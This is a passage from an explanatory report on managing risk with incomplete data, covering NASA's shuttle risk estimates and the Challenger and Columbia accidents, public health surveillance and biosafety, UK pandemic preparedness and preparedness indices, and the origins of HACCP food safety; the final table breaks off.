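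Most of the disagreement came from how the analysts treated the history of other rockets. Wiggins noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between once in 34 and once in 59 launches. The committee overseeing Wiggins's contract thought that record was out of date because some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. It chose a figure of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. Teledyne, working for the Air Force, went back to the data and found no quantitative basis for the committee's numbers. Feynman reported a similar check by the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable.

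These studies measured different things. Johnson's 1 in 100,000 covered one way a booster could fail, so it could have been correct even if the whole shuttle was much more dangerous. But NASA's managers quoted the same figure for the loss of the vehicle and crew, a risk that working engineers put at about 1 in 100. Five weeks after Challenger, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that the real risk would be 1 in 100,000 and added "that is our design objective", but an objective is not evidence that the shuttle was that safe.

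*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists another figure from 1983, a risk of about 1 in 35 of losing the crew, and attributes it to Robert Weatherwax, one of Teledyne's two authors. The figure probably comes from the Teledyne work, but it covers more than the boosters.

The shuttle program lost two vehicles in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The 1988 estimate of 1 in 78 implies 1.7 expected losses over that many flights. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 implies 0.00135, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of two or more losses. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely. They are consistent with anything from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 550 (a 95% range), which rules out management's figure but does not distinguish 1 in 78 from 1 in 35. The 1988 estimate's close match to the final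 record is therefore partly luck, especially as the analysts already knew about Challenger and covered only the launch phase, whereas Columbia broke up on its return.

An average also hides how much the risk changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* used NASA's last PRA model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights in retrospect. The risk fell almost tenfold over the life of the programme, but mostly in steps after the two accidents, with little improvement over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the risk at the first flight as 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would have had an 11% chance of completing 25 flights without a loss.

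### The O-rings and "normalization of deviance"

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, when hot gas escaped through a booster joint. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint were designed not to erode at all, but inspectors had found erosion, and signs that gas had blown past the rings, after earlier flights. Officials reviewed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying.

Feynman examined NASA's claim that the rings had "a safety factor of three". Officials based this on an earlier flight, in which gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring's radius, and a test in which a ring failed only once someone had cut it a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has not fallen down, but it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Nobody understood why some joints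 eroded and others did not, so nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times deeper. NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half.

He found the same drift in the main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to certify. Over time, officials applied the rule to separate parts, then limited certain turbine blades to 1,375 seconds, the running time at which cracks had already appeared. They finally argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Two separate groups of engineers had relaxed their standards in much the same way, which makes it harder to blame a few careless people.

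The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which no single step seems reckless to the people taking it. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The people responsible study it, decide that the risk is acceptable and go ahead with the flight. The flight succeeds, which seems to confirm their decision, and they use the abnormal behaviour as the standard for judging the next case.

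Vaughan at first believed, as the presidential commission did, that managers had bypassed safety procedures under pressure to launch. According to Jones's summary of her work, she found that they had followed the procedures. For instance, the commission had taken a "waiver" for a decision to ignore a constraint, when it was the product of a formal risk assessment. She blamed three conditions: a shared belief among the engineers and managers that the erosion was acceptable, pressure to produce flights, which made safety compromises routine, and divisions within the organisation that hid how serious the problem was. NASA could solve the problem by replacing the managers if they had broken the rules, but if they had followed them, their replacements would probably make the same decision.

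One of Jones's two objections to her account is that she does not consider whether the rules were bad. NASA required quantitative data to cancel a launch, so an engineer's concern was not enough. This objection is damaging because NASA had chosen not to collect much of the data that a worried engineer would need.

His other objection is that culture mattered less than the shuttle's design. The crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them, had no means of escape and depended on a fragile heat shield, so a healthier organisation would still have been flying a dangerous vehicle. Jones traces these choices to the end of risk analysis under Apollo. The retrospective estimate of 1 in 12 supports his view that the shuttle was dangerous, but it is less clear that PRA would have revealed the danger. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed PRA just before Challenger would have understated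 the risk about fivefold, because analysts did not yet appreciate how dangerous the O-rings and the tank's foam were. If the true risk was still near 1 in 12, such a study would have produced an estimate of roughly 1 in 60, which is far too low but more than 1,000 times the figure managers were quoting.

Engineers on any complex project tolerate many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and the phrase "normalization of deviance" also does not help them pick out the dangerous ones without hindsight. It is more useful to ask, as Feynman did, whether anyone understands the cause of an anomaly well enough to know how bad it could get.

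### How PRA came back

After Challenger, NASA and its contractors reviewed every failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) for the shuttle, and the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686. NASA could not give all of them priority, and an FMEA does not show which failures are likely. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) also reported that staff used the paperwork for critical items to justify keeping existing designs and made little effort to find creative ways to remove the faults. The council recommended quantitative methods for setting priorities.

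Many people at NASA still resisted PRA. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, some argued that the money for a full PRA would be better spent on strengthening the shuttle, but that makes sense only if managers already know what to strengthen. Others distrusted Bayesian methods as too subjective. In these methods, analysts start from a judgement about how likely a failure is and revise it as evidence arrives. But the engineering judgement NASA had been using was also subjective.

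Outsiders forced the first big study. To get approval for Galileo's launch, NASA had to pay for the independent analysis that produced the estimate of 1 in 78. The same study concluded that the plutonium posed little risk to the public, so NASA could publish an alarming figure for the shuttle and still launch the probe. At least in this case, the harm the Apollo-era Administrator had feared did not occur.

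Smaller studies showed what PRA could add. Two pilot projects completed shortly before the Galileo study found that a few critical items accounted for most of the risk, and that earlier analyses had missed several important failure modes. Parts rated below the most critical class contributed up to 30% of the total risk. One project also showed that a backup auxiliary power unit added a risk of its own, because its hydrazine fuel could leak and burn. A study of the heat shield in the early 1990s found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to look first.

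In July 1996, NASA Administrator Daniel Goldin ordered a PRA tool for decisions about shuttle upgrades. He complained, in remarks NASA later published, that the agency had spent billions of dollars on upgrades without knowing how much safer they made the shuttle. Numerical risk assessment had failed under Apollo, when General Electric's study gave managers one frightening number and no obvious way to respond to it. Goldin instead wanted help with a choice he had to make anyway. By 2002, NASA intended to use PRA in all its programmes.

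The tool had serious gaps at first. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reported in 2001 that it could not build fault trees and did not properly handle common-cause failures, so engineers had to do some of the work separately. The estimates also changed over time. NASA's 1995 study put the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 131, and an unpublished 1998 analysis put it at 1 in 234. After Columbia, the estimates ranged from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90.

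### Columbia and the technical authority

In 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the external tank had punctured the leading edge of the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole.

NASA had long known that foam came off the tank. The heat-shield study of the early 1990s found that shuttles had lost two tiles in flight, one after being hit by debris, probably from the tank's insulation. Two years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out that different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, although a fault in one could damage the other. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam to comply with a federal directive. Debris strikes increased, and Benjamin and colleagues retrospectively estimated that the total risk to the crew rose by about 80%. PRA was back in use by then, but nobody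 had stopped the foam strikes or established what they could do to the wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational problems behind Challenger. As with the O-rings, managers had seen foam damage on earlier flights and come to regard it as normal. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office that reported directly to the Administrator, but safety staff still depended for funding on the programmes they were checking. The shuttle's programme manager was responsible for safety, schedule and cost, so some compromise on safety was inevitable. The board's explanation closely follows Vaughan's, but she contributed to its report, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

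The board called for a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme to control technical requirements and any waivers from them. NASA's current rules contain a version of this idea. A project manager needs the agreement of the Technical Authorities before accepting a safety risk, though a more senior official can overrule their refusal.

It is hard to tell how much this protects crews. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without a loss, but at NASA's own per-flight risk estimates of 1 in 61 to 1 in 90, the chance of such a run was already between 70% and 78%. The retrospective model shows that the changes NASA made before flying again cut risk by about 35%, but it covers the vehicle and its operation and does not isolate the effect of giving someone a veto.

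### Unfinished reforms

NASA had no single official responsible for drawing together its largest risks until 2023, when it created the post of Agency Risk Management Officer. The first officer, Mary Skow, said on a NASA podcast that she started that November and had to work out what the job should involve. She combines risks from the agency's boards into one overview for its leaders. NASA still has no formal programme office for risk management.

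NASA had cybersecurity rules in place but had not fully carried out the work in four computer systems examined by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two of the systems came from the Orion crew capsule project and two from a power and propulsion unit for a planned station in lunar orbit. GAO's *NASA Needs to Fully Implement Risk Management* (2025) compared NASA's practice with seven steps from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which run from preparing the organisation to monitoring each system. GAO rated only one step, putting the chosen controls in place and documenting them, as complete across all four systems. NASA had partly completed each of the other six. GAO chose the systems deliberately, so its results do not describe NASA as a whole.

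Some of the faults came from confusion about responsibility. In February 2023, NASA changed its standard lists of security controls, but the lists for three of the four systems were not updated correctly because the guidance did not specify who should do it. In March 2024, an official mistakenly removed a label that marked one critical system for stricter controls, and nobody corrected the mistake until July. The agency's leaders were also slow. NASA approved an agency-wide cybersecurity risk strategy in May 2024, six years after GAO recommended one in May 2018.

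NASA also had no approved agency-wide assessment of cybersecurity risk. It told GAO that it uses a dashboard, updated in near real time, instead of a static document. This may be reasonable for a threat that changes daily, but as of May 2026 NASA had not given GAO evidence that the dashboard adequately combines the risks from separate systems. NASA agreed with seven of GAO's 16 recommendations, partly agreed with four and rejected five. GAO still lists all 16 as open.

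## How do public health agencies manage risk with incomplete data?

Public health agencies have developed ways to act on partial information and correct course as more arrives, because waiting for complete data in an outbreak is dangerous. NASA's engineers can test a valve until it breaks, but health officials may not know at first which organism is making people ill, how it spreads or how many people have it. If infections double every three days, waiting nine days to find out means eight times as many infections.

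### Surveillance

Disease surveillance starts with a case definition, a written rule for who counts as a case. Before a reliable test exists, officials usually keep the rule broad, such as anyone with a fever and cough who has recently visited an affected city. They tighten it once laboratories can confirm infections. A new definition changes the count even if the disease is spreading at the same rate. In February 2020, officials in the Chinese province of Hubei began to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive laboratory test in their COVID-19 count. They reported 14,840 new cases for a single day, including 13,332 from the new category.

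Doctors and laboratories report cases that fit a disease's case definition, and analysts compare the number of reports with what is usual for that place and season. They then decide how large an excess should raise an alarm. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If an agency monitors 100 diseases and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, staff will investigate about one false alarm a week.

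When an alarm seems real, officials act on it, such as by tracing contacts or closing a contaminated well. They then check whether the number of new reports falls, and tell the people who sent the reports what happened as a result. Agencies easily neglect this last step because it doesn't help control the current outbreak. But doctors who never hear back have little reason to keep reporting, which makes the data worse.

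### What a case count can show

The number of reported cases depends on three things:

reported cases = exposure × rate of harm × share reported

Exposure is the number of people who could have come to harm, the rate of harm is the fraction of them who did, and the share reported is the fraction of those cases that reached the agency. Suppose 10,000 people swim in a lake in June, 2% of them fall ill, and doctors report half of the illnesses. The agency receives 100 reports. In July, 30,000 people swim and the agency receives 200 reports. If doctors still report half of the illnesses, the rate of harm has fallen to about 1.3%, even though the number of reports has doubled.

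| | June | July, if doctors still report half | July, if doctors report a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmers | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Reported cases | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Actual cases | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Rate of illness | 2% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

An agency may see reports of illness from a lake double to 200 in July while exposure to the lake triples. If doctors reported the same share of illnesses as before, the illness rate fell by a third. If doctors were busier in July and the share they reported dropped from half to a quarter, the rate rose by a third. The agency cannot tell whether the lake became safer or more dangerous until it knows the share reported. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness.

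Agencies have several ways to estimate that share. One is to compare two independent lists of cases. If hospitals list 100 patients, laboratories list 80 and 40 people appear on both, then the hospitals found half of the laboratories' cases. They probably found about half of all cases too, so the true total is near 200:

total cases ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200

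Estimating total cases from the overlap between hospital and laboratory lists fails if the lists are not independent. Hospitals send samples from their sickest patients to laboratories, so the same people tend to appear on both lists, and the estimate comes out too low. Researchers can also test a random sample of the population for antibodies, or count how many more people died than usual.

Correcting an official death count for missed deaths can raise it greatly. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), gives an official worldwide death toll of 18,449 for the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic and an estimate of 284,000. If the estimate is right, governments recorded about one death in 15.

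### Rapid risk assessment

Officials often have to decide what to do before anyone can correct the data. For these decisions, the World Health Organization (WHO) gives its member countries a method that sorts the available information under three headings. Hazard covers the cause of the illness and its severity. Exposure covers who has come into contact with the cause or may do so. Context covers anything about the place that could make the event better or worse, including the capacity of its health services.

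Suppose six nurses from one hospital ward develop severe pneumonia and all the standard tests are negative. The hazard is an unknown organism that can make healthy adults very ill. It has probably spread from person to person, because the nurses share a ward, and an unknown number of patients and visitors have been exposed. The context is that the hospital's isolation rooms are full and a festival will bring crowds to the city next week.

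The team then judges how likely the event is to spread and how much harm it would do. According to WHO's *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool*, the team should also record what it does not know, state its confidence and recommend actions specific to the event. In the nurses' case, a reasonable assessment would be high risk with low confidence.

Confidence in a risk estimate is separate from the level of risk, and low confidence alone does not justify inaction. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds C ÷ L. Isolating a hospital ward might cost $1 million and prevent an outbreak that would cost $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an outbreak is above 1%. Officials do not need to know whether that chance is 10% or 60%. They would need a much better estimate before closing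 a whole city, which costs far more. This calculation assumes that the precaution works and that officials can roughly estimate both its cost and the loss it would prevent.

For the first hours, WHO has a shorter tool, the algorithm in its *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm*, which staff can apply even before they have fully verified an event. They consider whether the hazard is high-threat, who is exposed, how severe the illness is, how far it could spread and whether local services could cope. The answers lead to immediate actions that the agency chose beforehand, and staff revise the assessment as data come in. According to WHO's *Member State Rapid Risk Assessment tool* (2026), the longer assessment is mainly for serious events where no existing procedure prescribes the response.

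An agency that chooses its actions in advance doesn't have to argue about them when little is known and everyone is tired. But the assessment is still a judgement, and two teams may mean different things by "high", as American intelligence officials did by "serious possibility".

### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that study dangerous organisms also face incomplete information, since nobody can calculate the chance that a particular experiment will infect someone. They commonly match precautions to the danger in broad tiers. US guidance defines four biosafety levels, and Anthropic later modeled its AI Safety Levels on them.

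| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access, protective clothing, a ventilated cabinet for work that could release droplets |
| 3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | All open work in a cabinet, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
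| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, a shower on the way out |

The biosafety level depends on both the organism and the procedure. Scientists first consider how easily the organism infects people, by what route, how ill it makes them and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then look at the procedure. Spinning a sample in a centrifuge can put organisms into the air, and growing a culture produces far more of them than a patient's sample contains. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed laboratories to run routine diagnostic tests at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus.

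The last step is a local assessment of the staff's training, the condition of the equipment and anything else that makes this laboratory different from the one the guidance was written for. A biosafety committee at the institution usually reviews the result and can add precautions. In 2020, WHO revised its laboratory manual to rely more on local assessment. Laboratories now start with a core set of precautions and add to it based on their assessment, instead of treating a biosafety level as a fixed package.

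A system that matches laboratory precautions to the material being handled depends on knowing what that material is. In June 2014, staff at a level 3 laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them, saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours and sent material to laboratories with weaker precautions. Days later, they noticed growth on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. The CDC had to monitor dozens of staff who might have inhaled live anthrax, though none fell ill. The error was the decision that the material no longer needed level 3 precautions, and it would still have happened if both sets of laboratories had followed their own rules perfectly.

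### Theft and misuse of pathogens

Biosafety precautions such as inward airflow protect people from organisms that escape by accident, but they do not stop an employee from walking out with a vial, so governments add biosecurity rules for the most dangerous agents. In the United States, laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they can hold these agents. The FBI vets everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release. Laboratories that hold the agents most suitable for mass attacks must also keep assessing whether their cleared staff are trustworthy.

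Congress greatly strengthened these rules in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, even the best laboratory containment would not have prevented the attack, because Ivins was authorized to work with anthrax.

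Safety and security can also conflict. For safety, a laboratory should post a door sign naming the organism, so that firefighters know what is inside. A security officer may prefer to keep that information from visitors. Safety and security staff have to settle such questions together, because each group would otherwise weaken the other's safeguards.

### Incident command and exercises

Once an emergency starts, agencies need to know who is in charge. Many use the incident command system, which fire services in California developed after wildfires in 1970, when crews from different agencies struggled to work together. One person commands the response. Operations staff carry it out, planners gather information and draft the next steps, and others handle logistics and money. Each person reports to one supervisor, who should have no more than about seven subordinates. The team follows a written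 plan, which it replaces after a fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours.

In 2003, a US presidential directive required federal agencies to adopt the system, and the government made preparedness grants to states conditional on adopting it. Public health agencies had to adapt it because much of the work in an outbreak is finding out where it is, whereas a fire chief can see most of the fire. They add epidemiologists, laboratory staff and scientific advisers to the structure.

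Nigeria used this approach when a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014. The country already had an emergency operations centre for polio, and the government put the centre's deputy head in charge of the response. Staff traced nearly 900 contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases, eight of them fatal. They had some luck, since the traveller was visibly ill on arrival and went straight to hospital. But they also had a chain of command that the polio team already used every day, so they did not have to create one during the outbreak.

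Most countries rarely face a major public health emergency, so they rehearse for one. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario. In a command-post exercise, they pass messages and make decisions in close to real time. A full-scale exercise adds people and equipment in the field. Afterwards, participants hold an after-action review, where they compare what happened with what should have happened, ask why the two differed, and agree on changes.

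These reviews help only if someone makes the changes they recommend. In 2016, Scotland ran one exercise on pandemic influenza and another on MERS, a coronavirus that spreads from camels to people. Both highlighted the importance of protective equipment, as did the preparations for Cygnus, a large influenza exercise later that year. Hallett also found that exercises and real outbreaks had shown the need for a system of mass quarantine, yet the UK still had none in 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*, she recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, followed by a published report within three months and a published action plan, naming who will do what, within six months.

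### How the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic

In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed that the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Her account of what officials planned rests on strong evidence, because her team could compel witnesses to hand over documents and testify under oath. She does not try to estimate how many deaths better planning would have prevented.

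The government's risk assessments used "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each meant to stand for a whole group of risks. Infectious disease had two.

| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused about 8,100 known cases worldwide in 2002–03, four of them in the UK. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that a new outbreak of this kind was likely but said it could not estimate the impact. The Department of Health and Social Care used SARS as its only model anyway, so planners had no scenario in which something other than influenza became a pandemic. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, over 1,000 times the number of deaths in the 2019 scenario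 for an emerging disease.

The planners' influenza scenario was more than deadly enough. Their main mistake was to treat the spread of the disease as inevitable and concentrate on coping with the sick and the dead. Matt Hancock, health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". England's chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, agreed that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but said they also needed a plan for when that failed.

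Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the use of few scenarios. She told the Inquiry that her office lacked the staff to plan for everything and aimed to build general capabilities that people could adapt. Experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza as the largest threat, and it remains so. But people can adapt a capability only if it already exists, and planners who assume widespread infection have no reason to build a system for mass testing. Hallett argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS.

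She also thinks the assessments gave too much weight to likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the process in 2021, recommended setting priorities mainly by impact and by how well the country could prevent or handle an event, because likelihood is often hard to estimate with confidence. Probabilistic risk assessment is still useful to NASA, which can take failure rates from similar parts. A planner without such data who drops a risk because its probability looks too low may be relying on a guess.

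Other documents also gave false reassurance about preparedness. Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan several times but received only interim plans from individual health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The Welsh government's risk register indicated that Wales had become better able to cope with a pandemic, but the head of its civil service later admitted that the register's scores had given "some inappropriate assurance".

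Ministers often had no training in emergency planning, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not sufficiently challenge what they heard. Their advisers had too little freedom to disagree. Hallett attributes part of the problem to groupthink, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* defines as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Former prime minister David Cameron and two of his ministers also mentioned groupthink, but Civil Service World notes that other senior figures did not.

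Groupthink is easy to allege once a shared belief turns out to be wrong, but experts can also agree because the evidence points one way. Hallett's remedy would be useful in either case. She wants governments to bring in red teams, groups from outside the civil service whose job is to attack the assumptions behind a plan. A red team could have asked to see the SARS plan without having predicted COVID-19.

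### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The Global Health Security Index gave the UK's reputation some numerical support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019, scoring 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, along with their health systems, international commitments and wider vulnerability. The United States ranked first and the UK second, but within months both had very high death tolls.

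Early studies suggested that the Index was useless or even misleading. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that, by July 2020, countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a useful index should have had a negative correlation with deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a WHO assessment of countries' capacities, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37.

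But the pandemic had not reached every country at the same time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the UK for longer. The correlation there started at 0.52, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, so a study's conclusion would have depended on when it ended.

Poorly prepared countries also miss more of their deaths, so a well-prepared country can look worse simply because it counts better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) separates differences in counting from differences in deaths. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10% higher Index score was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths. After correction for missing data, it was associated with a 7% lower rate, though the difference was still not statistically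 significant. After further correction for age, the rate was 10% lower, at the edge of statistical significance.

Age matters because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and rich countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths to get around poor reporting and then adjusted for age in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age:

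comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

Suppose two countries each have a million people and 2,000 excess deaths, and the American rate is 0.1% below age 65 and 1% above it. If a fifth of the first country's people are over 65, it should expect 800 + 2,000 = 2,800 deaths, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.71. If only a twentieth of the second country's people are over 65, it should expect 950 + 500 = 1,450 deaths, so its ratio is 1.38. The younger country did almost twice as badly by this measure, even though the two death rates are identical.

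The Index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. Among countries with similar incomes, a score five points higher was still associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79, so income did not explain all of the relationship. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the Index, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same results, so hindsight in the scoring cannot explain them.

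Ledesma and colleagues present this as confirmation that preparedness saves lives, which goes further than their evidence. Many countries do not count all deaths, so researchers have to model excess mortality. Ledesma and colleagues tried three models and found a link between the overall score and mortality with only one of them. The link disappeared when they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. Two of the researchers, Bell and Nuzzo, also wrote the 2021 Index. They reported the unfavourable results themselves, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

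A more recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to the Index. It avoided much of the modelling by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but most of the relationship vanished when the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones. They conclude that the Index mainly measures how developed a country is. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample contains few poor countries, so preparedness may still matter in ways the study missed.

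The early finding that prepared countries did worse was therefore largely a measurement error, as Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) also concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. The evidence that preparedness led to better outcomes is weak, and none of these studies can show how the same country would have fared with a different score.

### Having a capacity and using it

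The United States had the highest score, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study had a lower age-adjusted death ratio. The United States had excellent laboratories, but early rules kept them from deploying tests quickly. States adopted different strategies, and officials gave the public mixed messages. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the best performers, which the researchers credit to fast, well-coordinated decisions. All three are also islands, which makes it easier to control who enters.

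The Index could not capture much of this because it was compiled from public information, which made it easier to check whether a country had a plan than whether anyone would follow it. Its scores for exercising response plans and for emergency response operations had almost no correlation with the death ratio (−0.12 and −0.03, neither statistically significant). The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, a measure of how well a state makes and carries out policy in general. These results suggest that a planner should be wary of counting plans and exercises as protection. They do not show that exercises are useless, since a score based on documents is a poor measure of how good the exercises were.

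The UK had similar trouble with protective equipment. The health department's top official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that supplies never ran out nationally, although some places had shortages and staff there used the wrong equipment. Hancock blamed the difficulty of getting supplies out of the stockpiles quickly. Counting masks in a warehouse would not have revealed this problem, but an exercise that involved delivering them to a hospital might have.

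The UK did not have the testing capacity it needed, and the people responsible disagreed about whose job it was to create it. Public Health England, then in charge of infectious disease, could develop a test for a new virus and pass it to hospital laboratories, but it planned for only a few hundred cases. In January 2017, it told government modellers that laboratories might run short in some outbreaks, but that it had done everything possible about this. Hancock complained that the agency refused to use private laboratories when it obviously needed them. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, replied that mass testing had never been part of its role.

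South Korea had prepared to contain much larger outbreaks than Britain had, and Wormald considered this difference decisive. In September 2016, the board of Britain's health department recognised that the department would struggle to track or quarantine thousands of people. The department set up a project to study how East Asian countries did it, then paused the project to free staff for other priorities. It was still paused when COVID-19 arrived.

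## How did a method for astronauts' food become public health regulation?

Pillsbury, NASA and the US Army developed hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) in the 1960s to protect astronauts from food poisoning, and many governments now require food companies to use it. The producer identifies the steps of production where a food could become dangerous and controls those steps, instead of relying on tests of the finished product. American regulators applied the method to canned food in 1973, but did not apply it to seafood and meat until the 1990s.

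### Why testing the food was not enough

In 1959, the US Army's food laboratory (later based in Natick, Massachusetts) asked the Pillsbury company to make food for space crews. The engineers worried that crumbs could float into the instrument panels, so Pillsbury gave its food bars an edible coating. Germs were a harder problem because food companies checked safety mainly by testing finished products, and a laboratory test destroys the sample. Ross-Nazzal (2007), in *Societal Impact of Spaceflight*, describes manufacturers testing so much of each batch that little was left for the flights.

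Suppose, for example, that a batch of 1,000 portions contains five contaminated ones. A laboratory that tests 100 portions at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it must test, and so destroy, 450 portions. If only one portion is contaminated, it must destroy 950 for the same chance. Even then, the laboratory can't tell from a positive result how the contamination got in.

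NASA's limits made this worse. Paul Lachance, who ran the flight food programme in Houston from 1963, allowed no staphylococcus or salmonella in any sample, and a single positive result meant throwing away the batch. Lachance (2006) recalled in *Oral History Transcript* that spices arrived heavily contaminated with pathogens and raw chicken almost always carried salmonella.

The solution came from engineering. Natick already used a "modes of failure" analysis, a relative of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), for medical supplies. In July 1963, the Apollo programme began requiring its contractors to map their processes and find the points where something critical could fail. NASA had spacecraft hardware in mind, but it also considered food critical to the mission. Pillsbury's lead microbiologist, Howard Bauman, and his colleagues therefore had to trace each food from raw ingredient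 to sealed package.

This revealed hazards that tests of the finished food would not have explained. For example, telephones in the production rooms were a source of bacteria. Swift, which supplied the meat from Chicago's filthy stockyards, built a polyethylene clean room. For most Apollo foods, NASA specified 17 stations where inspectors had to accept or reject the product, and contractors recorded where ingredients came from and who had handled them. NASA still tested samples of the finished food, but mainly to check that the process had worked.

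The participants disagree about who deserves the credit. Lachance attributed the term "critical control point" to NASA, though he admitted it does not appear in his copy of the 1963 document. *The origin and concept of HACCP* (Bauman, 1995) credits Pillsbury with developing the basics, helped by NASA and the military. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) traces the idea of control points to munitions makers who needed reliable shells. Sperber had worked for Pillsbury, so none of these accounts comes from a disinterested outsider. But they agree that the method combined engineers' failure analysis with a food company's knowledge of its own production line.

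### The seven principles

The original method had three principles: analyse the hazards, find the critical control points and monitor them. Pillsbury soon added critical limits and corrective actions. In 1992, a US advisory committee and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, added verification and record-keeping. The table applies all seven principles to a fictional apple juice producer.

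| Principle | What the juice producer does |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Notes that apples may carry the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 from animal droppings |
| Identify the critical control points | Chooses pasteurisation, because washing the apples may leave bacteria behind |
| Set critical limits | Requires at least 71°C for at least six seconds |
| Monitor | Records the temperature and flow rate continuously |
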